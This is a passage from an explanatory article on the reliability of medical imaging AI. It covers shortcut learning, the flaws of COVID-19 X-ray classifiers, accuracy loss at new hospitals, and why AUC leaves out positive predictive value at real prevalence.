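The mathematics of this kind of CNN helps explain the result. For a heat map M with H rows and W columns,

Σᵤ Σᵥ M(u, v) = H × W × (z − b)

where z is the model's raw score for the disease and b is a constant. The map is therefore the score itself, spread out over the picture. If the model is confidently wrong, the map will show strong evidence for the wrong answer, usually inside the chest.

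The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. DeGrave's team used heat maps from many images to form suspicions about a model, then checked them by experiment. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a single map can show that a single prediction is wrong. They didn't test shortcuts directly or study how radiologists use the maps, and their score would have missed a chest drain because drains lie within the chest. Together, the studies support using heat maps during development to look for problems, but not relying on doctors to catch errors from the maps.

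### Do larger pre-trained models avoid shortcuts?

Developers increasingly start from foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of images, often without diagnostic labels, and then adapted to particular tasks. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) points out that training without labels rewards a network for capturing whatever patterns recur in the images. Stains and scanners leave recurring patterns that differ between hospitals, so the network learns them along with the biology, even when its training images are varied.

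*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models on tissue images. For all but one, a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the model's output with 93–99% accuracy, according to Ebbert and Della Corte. When models built on these outputs mistook one cancer for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the other cancer from the same hospital. This is better evidence than the classifier's accuracy alone because it links traces of the hospital in the output to actual mistakes.

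*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes how Kömen and colleagues extended the test to 20 models and 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the patches more by centre than by biology. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the models' output for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance. Zhang and colleagues found that slides from different patients at one hospital resembled each other more than slides from different hospitals did. This effect was larger in a model that processes whole slides than in one that processes patches.

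Foundation models for chest X-rays seem to have the drain problem as well. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match images to text, and all six did worse on pneumothorax images without drains. The gap is not always large. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the output of one of these models and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also checked five images without pneumothorax that were labeled "no drain" and found a drain in three, so errors in the drain labels make the comparison less reliable.

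Other diseases can act as shortcuts too. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one finding at a time to normal chest X-rays, then tested four existing models on the edited images, two of them foundation models. Adding one finding raised the models' scores for others. In Ark+, the foundation model least affected, an added lung mass raised the score for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. Part of the rise may be legitimate, because the generator often enlarged the heart when asked only for a different finding. But that would not explain why adding fluid in the lungs also raised the score for a hernia.

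Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on real and edited images together. This largely removed the effect and improved the AUC for five of six findings on images from other hospitals. But the new model tended to miss a second disease when one was already present, probably because each edited image had only one added finding.

Pathology researchers have made progress by retraining the foundation models themselves. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every model tested became more robust to differences between medical centres, with gains of 0.048 to 0.366 on an index whose best values were around 0.9. The models became only slightly worse at grouping tissue of the same kind. However, forcing a model to ignore all differences between hospitals may also remove useful information, since hospitals can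 differ in their patients as well as their scanners.

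## What happened to the hundreds of COVID-19 imaging models?

The COVID-19 classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues examined were a few among hundreds. The World Health Organization first heard of an unexplained pneumonia in China on 31 December 2019. By 7 April 2020, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, had found 34 models for diagnosing the disease from medical images. They updated this living review as new work appeared, and by 1 July they had found 75. That is an undercount, because they stopped adding new preprints in May.

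Researchers had a good reason to build these models. The standard COVID-19 test, PCR, detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. In the first months of the pandemic, laboratories could not keep up with demand, results could take days, and the test missed some infected people. Almost every hospital has an X-ray machine, so a classifier that recognised COVID-19 on an X-ray could have helped doctors decide whom to isolate or test first.

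Researchers used whatever images they could get. Some teams had scans from hospitals, mostly in China, and others used public collections. *Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19* (Montazeri, ZahediNasab et al., 2021) covers 44 imaging studies up to 24 May 2020, 25 of which used public collections. Many of these collections let anyone upload images, and some of the images came from PDFs of journal articles. Most teams then took the usual approach of retraining a network already trained on everyday photographs.

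The reported scores were often excellent, but many samples were tiny. One early model in the living review had 100% sensitivity and 82% specificity on a test of 27 people. One more mistake would have lowered one of those figures by 6 to 9 percentage points. Another model had an AUC of 0.996 on a test in which the COVID-19 patients were from China and the others were from the United States, so a network could get that score by telling the two countries' scans apart.

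### How 2,212 studies became 62

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) looked for every paper from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that introduced a model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, narrowed them to 415 by title and abstract, and kept 319 after reading the full texts. Only 62 of these described their methods well enough for somebody else to repeat, and the team judged that none of those 62 models was of potential clinical use. The figure of 62 comes from the 2021 journal version. The preprint, which counted 61, is the source of the 319 and of the detailed figures below.

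The documentation check removed most of the papers. Roberts and colleagues required deep learning papers to report eight items from the CLAIM guideline, and 215 of 254 failed. Of those, 61% did not properly explain how the researchers had chosen the final model, and 58% did not explain how they had prepared the images. The check did not test whether the models worked, and the team excluded several papers it considered high-quality, including some from the journals *Radiology* and *Cell*.

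Later accounts often get the review's numbers wrong. The team picked out 415 papers that looked relevant from their titles and abstracts, then dropped nearly 100 of them after reading further. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), the team looked at 415 tools and concluded that none was fit for clinical use. The University of Cambridge's news release about the review, *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, puts the number of unsuitable models at more than 300. A hospital should not use a model that nobody can reproduce, but the reviewers did not show that the undocumented models were inaccurate.

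### Merged collections and children's X-rays

The reviewers rated the risk of bias in each of the 61 papers, meaning the risk that the study's design made the model look better than it was. They considered the patients, the image features, the diagnoses and the analysis. They found a high risk in at least one of these areas in 54 papers, and an unclear risk in at least one area in the other seven.

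Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and released under a new name. The creator of one merged several collections without noticing that one of them already contained another. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on another may therefore be testing the model on images it was trained on, as happened with the Kaggle brain tumour sets. In one of the 61 papers, the researchers reported external validation on a collection that included both of their training sets.

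Sixteen of the papers took their control images from a collection of chest X-rays of children aged one to five, often without mentioning the children's ages. The COVID-19 images were mostly of adults. A small child's ribcage looks different from an adult's, so a network could score well by separating children from adults. The collection also circulated on Kaggle, where many researchers credited it to the wrong person.

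Small samples were common too. Of the 32 diagnostic models whose training images the reviewers could count, 19 were trained on fewer than 2,000 images and only six were tested on more than 1,000. Of all 61 papers, 47 reported only internal tests, and 12 reported tests on truly external data.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) measured how misleading an internal test could be. They trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from the NIH, all cropped to the lungs. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. Because the second AUC was below 0.5, the features that the network associated with COVID-19 were probably more common in the new pneumonia images than in the new COVID-19 images.

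They then retrained the network with 80 images from each of two new sources, and its accuracy on those sources improved. However, one source supplied only COVID-19 images and the other only pneumonia images, so the network may have learned to tell the sources apart rather than the diseases. Heat maps did not settle which it had learned.

The choice of reference standard caused another problem. Some researchers hoped that a classifier would catch infections that PCR missed, but they used PCR results as the labels. If a model correctly flagged a patient with a false negative PCR result, that would count as an error. Roberts and colleagues note that such a test can never show that a model is better than PCR. In other studies, readers labeled the same images that the model was given, so the model was predicting their opinions.

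### What the living review found

In the third update of the living review, Wynants and colleagues covered 232 models, including those that use symptoms or blood tests. They rated 226 at high risk of bias and six as unclear. Among the models based on images, 73% came from studies that collected patients in an inappropriate or unclear way. Researchers typically gathered known COVID-19 cases and a separate group of people without it, but doctors would use the model on patients who all have suspicious symptoms. For 52% of the image-based models, it was unclear whether the control patients had suspected COVID-19.

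The reviewers found only one imaging model whose developers had plotted its predicted risks against actual outcomes, and it seemed well calibrated on external data. They singled out two models as promising enough to validate further, but neither was an imaging model.

Montazeri and colleagues also advised against using any of the models they reviewed. In their table, 41 of the 44 studies have a high risk of bias and the risk for the other three is unclear. The three reviews include some of the same studies, so they are not independent samples of the literature. But separate teams made the ratings, which matters because Roberts's group was building its own COVID-19 tool and was therefore judging its competitors.

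### Ten published designs on hospital X-rays

Risk of bias is a judgement about a study's methods, and a model from a badly designed study might still work. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) tested model performance more directly in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*. They retrained each of ten published designs, including ordinary CNNs, a vision transformer and a combination of several networks, on 20,515 X-rays from a national database of British hospital images. Of these X-rays, 8,337 were from patients with COVID-19.

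They labelled an image positive if the patient had a positive PCR test between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it. They left all Leeds patients out of the training data to use a Leeds hospital trust for external validation, and added a public collection from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

| Test images | Number of X-rays | Share with COVID-19 | AUCs of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
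| Held-out images from the national database | 824 | 33% | 0.63–0.75 |
| Leeds | 11,204 | 16% | 0.65–0.78 |
| Granada | 852 | 50% | 0.59–0.71 |

Many of the original papers reported AUCs above 0.90. Harkness and colleagues retrained the networks, so their lower results show what the same designs could do with larger and better-documented data, not how far any original model would fall at a new hospital. The retrained models did about as well in Leeds as on held-out images from the database they were trained on, so moving to a new hospital cannot explain most of the gap. The original tests were probably easier, since their COVID-19 and control images often came from different places.

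In Leeds, the best model caught 65% of the COVID-19 cases at a threshold of 0.5, but only 34% of its positive results were correct. It had trouble distinguishing COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. In a group of patients whose records showed who had another pneumonia, its AUC was 0.88 after the researchers excluded those who did. Doctors can't exclude those patients, and much of their job is telling them apart from patients with COVID-19.

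Radiologists had rated the severity of the cases in the Spanish collection. The best model missed about a third of the severe cases, 70% of the moderate ones and 94% of the mild ones. It also missed 99% of the infected patients whose X-rays looked normal, but no reader could be expected to identify those from the image. The lower AUCs in Granada may partly reflect labelling, because an X-ray there counted as positive only if the patient had tested positive within 24 hours of it.

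Harkness and colleagues describe the models' performance on British patients as comparable to radiologists', but this claim is weak because they took the radiologists' figures from other studies with other patients. They also give the AUC from one of those studies as 0.71 in one place and 0.78 in another. The best model's AUC in Leeds was 0.78, so it either beat the radiologists in that study or tied with them, depending on which figure is correct.

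They also compare the leading models' accuracy, 69–75%, with 76–84% for radiologists in another study. Accuracy depends heavily on the share of patients who have the disease. Since 84% of the Leeds X-rays were negative, a program that called every X-ray negative would have been 84% accurate, better than all ten models and as good as the best group of radiologists.

### Does the emergency excuse the early work?

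James Rudd, a senior member of Roberts's team, acknowledged that people badly wanted information early in the pandemic and that some publications were "no doubt rushed". A rough model can be useful to other researchers if it is shared quickly and labeled as rough, and some of the flaws were hard to avoid. Roberts and colleagues rated samples of fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as a high risk of bias for sample size, but few teams could have collected 500 by March 2020. Because the disease was new, there was also no archive of COVID-19 images. Researchers had to take them from new sources, and the easiest place to find control images was an older collection.

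The emergency does little to excuse the other flaws, since it takes little time to read in a dataset's description that its patients are small children, or to write down how the final model was chosen. Before 2020, developers were already merging datasets, skipping external validation and building new models instead of testing old ones, and they still do. Wynants told MIT Technology Review that the pandemic had exposed problems "that we've been dragging along for some time". She thought that if researchers had tested existing models instead of making new ones, hospitals might have had something useful by then.

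Some teams did careful work under the same pressure. One of the two promising models in the third update predicts which patients will die in hospital. Its developers built it from the records of 35,463 British patients and tested it on 22,361 later ones, all within the first months of the pandemic. However, data such as a patient's age are much easier to collect from many hospitals than scans, so this doesn't prove that an imaging team could have done the same.

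The excuse also doesn't apply once a hospital uses the model on patients. Wynants and Driggs both said hospitals had used a few of the algorithms they reviewed. Wynants had trouble learning which ones because some hospitals had signed non-disclosure agreements with the sellers. She feared the tools might have harmed patients but had no documented case.

### Did any imaging model prove useful later?

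The MIT Technology Review article is subtitled "None of them helped", which goes further than the reviews do, because the reviewers judged the quality of studies and did not measure what happened to patients. There is better support from workshops held in late 2020 by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science, where participants broadly agreed that AI tools had made little or no difference to the fight against COVID-19.

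The workshops and reviews did not cover later developments. Roberts and colleagues stopped searching in October 2020. Wynants and colleagues dropped diagnostic models from the final version of their review, published in 2022, because COVID-19 testing had become widely available after the summer of 2020. An imaging model may have helped some hospital later without appearing in either review. But the main reason for diagnosing COVID-19 from an X-ray had largely disappeared before most of the models had a proper external test.

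The final version of the review by Wynants and colleagues covers 606 developments or validations of models that predict who will catch COVID-19 or become seriously ill. They rated 29 of these at low risk of bias and named five models that had performed adequately in low-risk studies. None of the five is an image classifier. For a future outbreak, Harkness and colleagues suggest combining X-rays with symptoms, medical history and known exposure, which is closer to how doctors make the diagnosis.

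## How much does accuracy fall at a new hospital?

Most classifiers do somewhat worse on images from a hospital that supplied no training data. The typical published loss is a few hundredths of AUC, but some models lose far more, and a few do no better than guessing. The loss depends partly on how the new hospital differs from the old one.

### What differs between two hospitals

Dataset shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort shifts into changes in how the hospital takes its images, who the patients are, how the disease manifests, how common it is, and how people label the images. Any of these can also change over time within one hospital.

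Hospitals differ most obviously in their scanners and protocols. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software on stored images of 115,973 women from five screening services in the UK's National Health Service. The software flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. The higher rate meant about 216 more alarms among the 4,692 women imaged on the newer machine.

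Accuracy depends on patient mix even when the equipment is the same. The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports a test by Benčević and colleagues of software that outlines skin lesions. The overlap between the software's outline and the reference outline, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.904 for light skin and 0.744 for dark skin. A clinic with a larger share of dark-skinned patients than the training hospital would get worse average results from the same software.

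A model's sensitivity can vary greatly with the severity of the cases it sees. The best COVID-19 model that Harkness and colleagues tested in Granada caught most of the severe cases but very few of the mild ones. At those rates, it would catch about half of all cases in a hypothetical hospital where 60% were severe, 30% moderate and 10% mild, but about 19% if 10% were severe, 30% moderate and 60% mild.

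Disease prevalence often varies with the type of hospital. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% at the others. If a model had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both places, about 76% of the tumours it flagged would be malignant at the cancer centres and only 50% elsewhere. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) says that when prevalence changes, developers need to revisit the predicted risks, the threshold and the way they measure performance.

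Labelling rules can change the score for the same model and images. Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time. Sensitivity was 54.1% when they also counted cancers that came to light over the next 39 months, including at the next screening visit. The first human reader caught 43.7% on the same wider count, so the lower figure doesn't mean the software was poor. Readers also apply the same rule differently. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test in which seven expert radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52.

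The mammography study also shows that a threshold can become outdated. Kelly and colleagues set the software's threshold using images from about 2016, then ran it silently at two of the services in late 2023 and early 2024. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so the software still ranked cases as well as before. But its scores had shifted, so the old threshold flagged far too many healthy women.

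The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks. The software then flagged 6.7% of women at the first service and 10% at the second, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at each. The team's limit was two percentage points above the human rate, which the first service now met, but the second was still well over it.

A single outside test rarely covers all of these shifts. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* separates tests on later patients, new places, new devices and new populations, and points out that passing one does not show that a model will pass the others. A model might do well at five hospitals that use the same make of camera and then fail on images from another make.

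### What the large reviews measured

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested diagnostic models on outside images. The studies covered 86 algorithms, nearly half of them for the chest. Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full spread of the results, shown here as numbers of algorithms:

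| Change on outside images (scale of 0 to 1) | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

Performance fell at least slightly for 70 of the 86, including 28 of the 40 in the middle row. If outside images were no harder, there would be about as many rises as falls, so 70 falls is far more than chance would explain. Any single fall could more easily be due to chance, because the outside test sets were usually much smaller than the development sets.

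Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger fall in accuracy and found none. The studies may have been too varied to show a pattern, since they differed in body part, disease and measure of performance. Another possible reason is that the fall has several causes, some of which have little to do with the new hospital. If a developer let test images into the training data or chose the best of 20 versions by test score, the internal score was too high. The outside test then gives a more accurate score, and the model would have done no better on new patients at the original hospital.

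AUC can also fall because the new patients are more alike, since patients with similar features get similar scores and are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which the median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 on outside patients. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from testing the models on a more uniform group.

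A model's score on outside images can also be too high. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model does better on outside images than on internal ones, since the two datasets may share images or the outside dataset may not represent real patients.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, found that 169 (31%) included external validation. In 60 of those, the outside images came from public collections. In the 77 studies where internal and external results could be compared directly, performance fell by 6% on average. Results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and the fall was 10% or less in 60 of the 77 studies.

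These averages may be too kind. The reviewers suspected selective publication because so many of the models did well both at home and elsewhere.

*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* also reports a lower pooled AUC in external tests (0.90) than in internal ones (0.93). Sensitivity was 83% in external tests and 89% in internal ones. Only eight studies had an external test, and the internal and external groups contain different models, so these differences don't measure how far any one model's accuracy fell.

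### Mammography models under independent testing

Mammography is well suited to outside testing because many companies sell software for it and screening programmes keep large archives. In *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation* (2022), Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2020 for tests on real screening images. They left out tests that used only public collections, because many developers had trained their models on those. They then examined 25 papers in detail and excluded 12 that had split one dataset into training and test parts, which left 13.

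The AUC of the software working alone ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 across the 13 studies. The software did better than radiologists in three of the five studies that compared them and worse in the other two. In the five studies in which radiologists used the software, their AUC rose by 0.028 to 0.115. Ten of the 13 studies tested commercial products.

All 13 studies were retrospective, and some of their test sets had a much higher share of cancers than screening does. In the studies where radiologists read cases for the research, the test sets had 122 to 500 examinations, of which 66 to 160 showed cancer. Screening in the British services found cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. A radiologist who knows that many of the cases are cancers will probably read them differently, so the comparisons with radiologists may not hold in a screening clinic.

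Research models can do much worse on outside data. *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification* tested six models, three already published and three built for the study. On one dataset, the published models' reported AUCs were 0.88 to 0.95, and the study's own models reached 0.71 to 0.79. On three outside datasets, the six models' AUCs ranged from 0.44, which is worse than chance, to 0.65.

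Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a more carefully designed model. It first classifies the edge of a breast lump by comparing it with typical examples, then uses that classification to estimate whether the lump is malignant. A radiologist marked the edges in some of the training images so that the model would focus on them. The researchers trained it at Duke University and tested it on images from Emory University and iCAD, an imaging software company.

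One model recognised the type of edge with an AUC of 0.95 at Duke, 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 at iCAD. The AUC for predicting malignancy fell by an average of 0.12 across this model and two comparison models. Most of the Duke test images came from GE machines and all the Emory ones from Hologic machines, and Emory had a larger share of women aged 50 or under. The test sets were small (58 patients at Emory and 49 at Duke), and the margins of error for the malignancy AUCs overlapped.

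At every site, between 92% and 100% of the model's strongest responses fell inside the radiologists' boxes, so it was still responding to the right areas. A model can therefore avoid shortcuts outside the lesion and still do badly when lesions look different on a new machine.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for CT and MRI studies published since 2022 with both internal and external results. Only six qualified:

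| Task | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or normal, chest CT | AUC 0.91 | AUC 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.91 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, brain MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.93 |
| Nasopharynx (upper throat), MRI | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.88 |
| Type of bone metastasis, CT | Accuracy 92.3% | Accuracy 91.1% |
| Neck fracture, CT | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

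The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, but a fall in accuracy can come mainly from one kind of error, as it did with the neck fracture model. In an outside test on older trauma patients, 50 with a fracture and 50 without, the model's sensitivity held but its specificity fell to 70%. At that rate it would raise 15 false alarms among the 50 patients without a fracture, compared with three at the original specificity. The reviewers suggest that age-related changes in neck anatomy or differences in scan quality may explain the drop.

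The multiple sclerosis model did well partly because its developers had added computer-generated lesions to the training images. Without those lesions, its external AUC was 0.84. Suleman and colleagues also noticed that accuracy fell less for models trained at several hospitals, but six studies are too few to show whether that training was the reason.

Estimates of how many studies include external validation vary widely. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, reviewed 91 studies from 2025 and found external validation in 75.8% of them. However, their search returned only papers that mentioned at least one of "bias", "external validation", "generalizability", "reproducibility" and "data leakage". Papers that include external validation are much more likely to use those terms, so the figure overstates the share in the field.

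Even in this favourable sample, only 30.8% of the studies reported calibration, and 18.7% compared the model with human experts on the same task. Only one of the 26 classification studies compared the model with experts.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) found external validation in two of 61 studies (3.3%). It included only studies that used some method of explaining the model's output, so this share may not be typical of dental imaging. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (October 2026) found external validation in 18.8% of studies.

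The 31% for papers from 2015 to 2019 and the quarter of recent foundation-model studies with a confirmed external test are probably better guides to the field than 75.8% or 3.3%, and they give little sign that external testing has become routine. In the brain tumour review, externally tested models had slightly higher average scores than untested ones, possibly because teams with strong models are more willing to test them externally, which would complicate comparisons between the two groups.

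### Models that held up

Some of the better results come from models that read retinal photographs. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (Luo and Wang, 2026) pooled 14 studies of models that detect age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, when it is advanced enough that the patient should see a specialist. Studies with external validation had a pooled sensitivity of 0.91 and specificity of 0.94, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for the others, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

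This comparison is between groups of studies, so it can't show that any one model kept its accuracy when it moved to a new hospital. Individual results ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 for sensitivity and from 0.66 to 1.00 for specificity. Most of the studies left out photographs that were too poor to grade, which a clinic can't do.

These models might still perform well at new hospitals because two of the main kinds of shift were small. Most of the studies used desktop cameras with a similar field of view, and nearly all the graders followed one of a few established scales. Specificity seemed lower with smartphone cameras, but only two studies used them.

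Some individual models have also kept their accuracy at new sites. The prostate model in the table above, a commercial product, had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67% on outside patients, almost the same as in internal testing. Google's mammography software performed about equally well at five British services that used different machines and ways of reading mammograms. Its developers had deliberately trained it on images from many countries, sites and manufacturers.

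A few models score higher at a new hospital. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes a model for this eye cancer that had an AUC of 0.864 where it was developed and 0.931 at the Mayo Clinic. The review suggests that the two groups of patients differed in how often their lesions became cancerous. If so, the higher score may be due more to easier cases than to a better model.

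### Can anyone validate a model once and for all?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a good result at one hospital in one year does not establish that a model will work at another hospital or in later years. Patients and measurements differ between places, and both change over time.

The evidence comes mostly from models that use patient records, but the reasoning applies equally to images. Researchers tested one model, which predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital, on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its pooled AUC was 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new group. The accuracy of its predicted risks varied even more. Overall, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, and the plausible range for a new group was 23 to 189.

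A model can also go out of date while its AUC stays the same. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery, and a study compared its predictions with actual deaths for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

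Using a model can make its predictions wrong. If doctors successfully treat the patients it marks as high-risk, fewer of them will fall ill than it predicted.

Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to report how much a model's performance varies between places instead of declaring it valid after one good result. They accept that good results from tens of varied places would be reassuring, even though no amount of testing can prove that a medical test will work everywhere in future, and they want more validation studies. They also question journals that require every paper on a new model to include an external test, because a team could try several hospitals and report only the one where the model did best.

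### What a local test requires

If results from other hospitals can't show how accurate a model will be at a new one, that hospital has to test it on its own patients before using it, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend. They cite a rule of thumb that an external test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, usually the patients with the disease. If a model detects the disease in 90 of 100 patients who have it, its true sensitivity plausibly lies between about 84% and 96%. If it detects 18 of 20, the range is roughly 77% to 100%, too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

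Collecting 100 cases of a rare disease takes a long time. In the silent mammography test, one of the two services found 23 cancers among 3,220 women in about two months, so it would need around nine months to reach 100. Counting cancers that appear between screening visits takes up to three years longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking whether the software works for a particular group of women, such as an ethnic group, requires about 150 to 200 cancers in that group.

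A hospital could save time by using stored images of past cases, but in the mammography study, a threshold that suited images from 2016 was wrong by 2023. Stored images are most useful if they are recent and come from every machine the hospital still uses. Running the software silently on new patients can then reveal a bad threshold within a few weeks, because staff can count alarms without knowing the diagnoses.

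Counting alarms can mislead, though. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes methods that estimate a change in prevalence from a model's outputs and its known error rates. In the simplest version, if a model flags a share q of patients, the prevalence p is

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The share of patients a model flags can be used to estimate prevalence only if the model's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. Google's software had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 94.1% for cancers found at screening. It flagged 10.9% of women on the newer Hologic machine, which would imply a prevalence of nearly 6%. The real figure was probably below 1%, and the extra alarms came from the change of machine. Distinguishing a rise in prevalence from a change in accuracy requires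 finding out which of the flagged patients are ill.

Hospitals can also monitor the images a model receives. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated changes in patients and images. Performance dropped considerably on poor-quality images and on patients with other illnesses, two things hospitals may not routinely record. A program that compares new images with old ones could warn of these changes before diagnoses arrive, but it can't measure how much accuracy has fallen. Kelly and colleagues expect hospitals can correct for moderate changes by moving the threshold, while a large change in how the images are taken may mean retraining the model.

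## What does a high AUC leave out?

If a model keeps its AUC at a new hospital without help from leakage or shortcuts, the AUC correctly measures how often the model scores a diseased patient above a healthy one. But before using the model, the hospital would also want to know how many people it will flag and how many of those will be ill, and neither number can be calculated from the AUC alone.

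Take an invented population of 10,000 people who come for screening. Of these, 100 (1%) have the disease and 9,900 do not.

### Two tests with the same AUC

Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a disease. A test with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 finds 95 of the 100 cases and raises 2,970 false alarms. A test with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 finds 70 cases and raises 495 false alarms.

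Each test has a single threshold, so it gives a single point on the ROC plot. The area under the straight lines from that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.825 for both tests.

Switching from the second test to the first would find 25 more cases and cause 2,475 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra case. That may be acceptable if a false alarm means another photograph, but probably not if it means a lung biopsy. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which women would accept 500 false alarms in breast screening for one more cancer found, so those women would choose the first test.

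A model's AUC averages its performance over all possible score thresholds, including ones that no doctor would use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, when the scores are accurate risks, this average weights each threshold by how often the model returns that score. If a model gives most people a risk near 2%, its AUC mainly reflects decisions made at a threshold near 2%, whether or not a doctor would act at that level.

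An AUC of 0.88 also doesn't mean the model classifies 88% of patients correctly. Parodi and colleagues show that, for a smooth and symmetrical ROC curve, the AUC is higher than the share of correct classifications at the best threshold. The gap is largest, at 7 percentage points, when the AUC is about 0.88. In one example, a hormone test on 79 patients had an AUC of 0.922 and classified 83.5% of them correctly.

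### How many of the alarms are real?

Many researchers would try a test on a balanced set, with as many diseased people as healthy ones. If the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, then among 5,000 of each it flags 4,500 diseased people and 500 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is 90%.

In the screening population, the same test flags 90 people with the disease and 990 without it. The positive predictive value is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. The test is no worse at telling the two groups apart, but there are now 99 healthy people for every diseased one. In general,

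positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For half the alarms to be real at the same sensitivity, the test could raise only 90 false alarms, which requires a specificity of 99.1%. Few of the classifiers in the earlier sections come close to that specificity.

Only 10 of the 8,920 people the test doesn't flag have the disease, so a negative result lowers a person's risk from 1% to 0.11%. The test could be useful for deciding who needs no further attention, even though more than nine in ten of its positive results are false.

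In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate a model's results at the prevalences likely in practice. This takes only a few lines of arithmetic once sensitivity and specificity are known, but they note that researchers rarely do it.

### Is it worth acting on the result?

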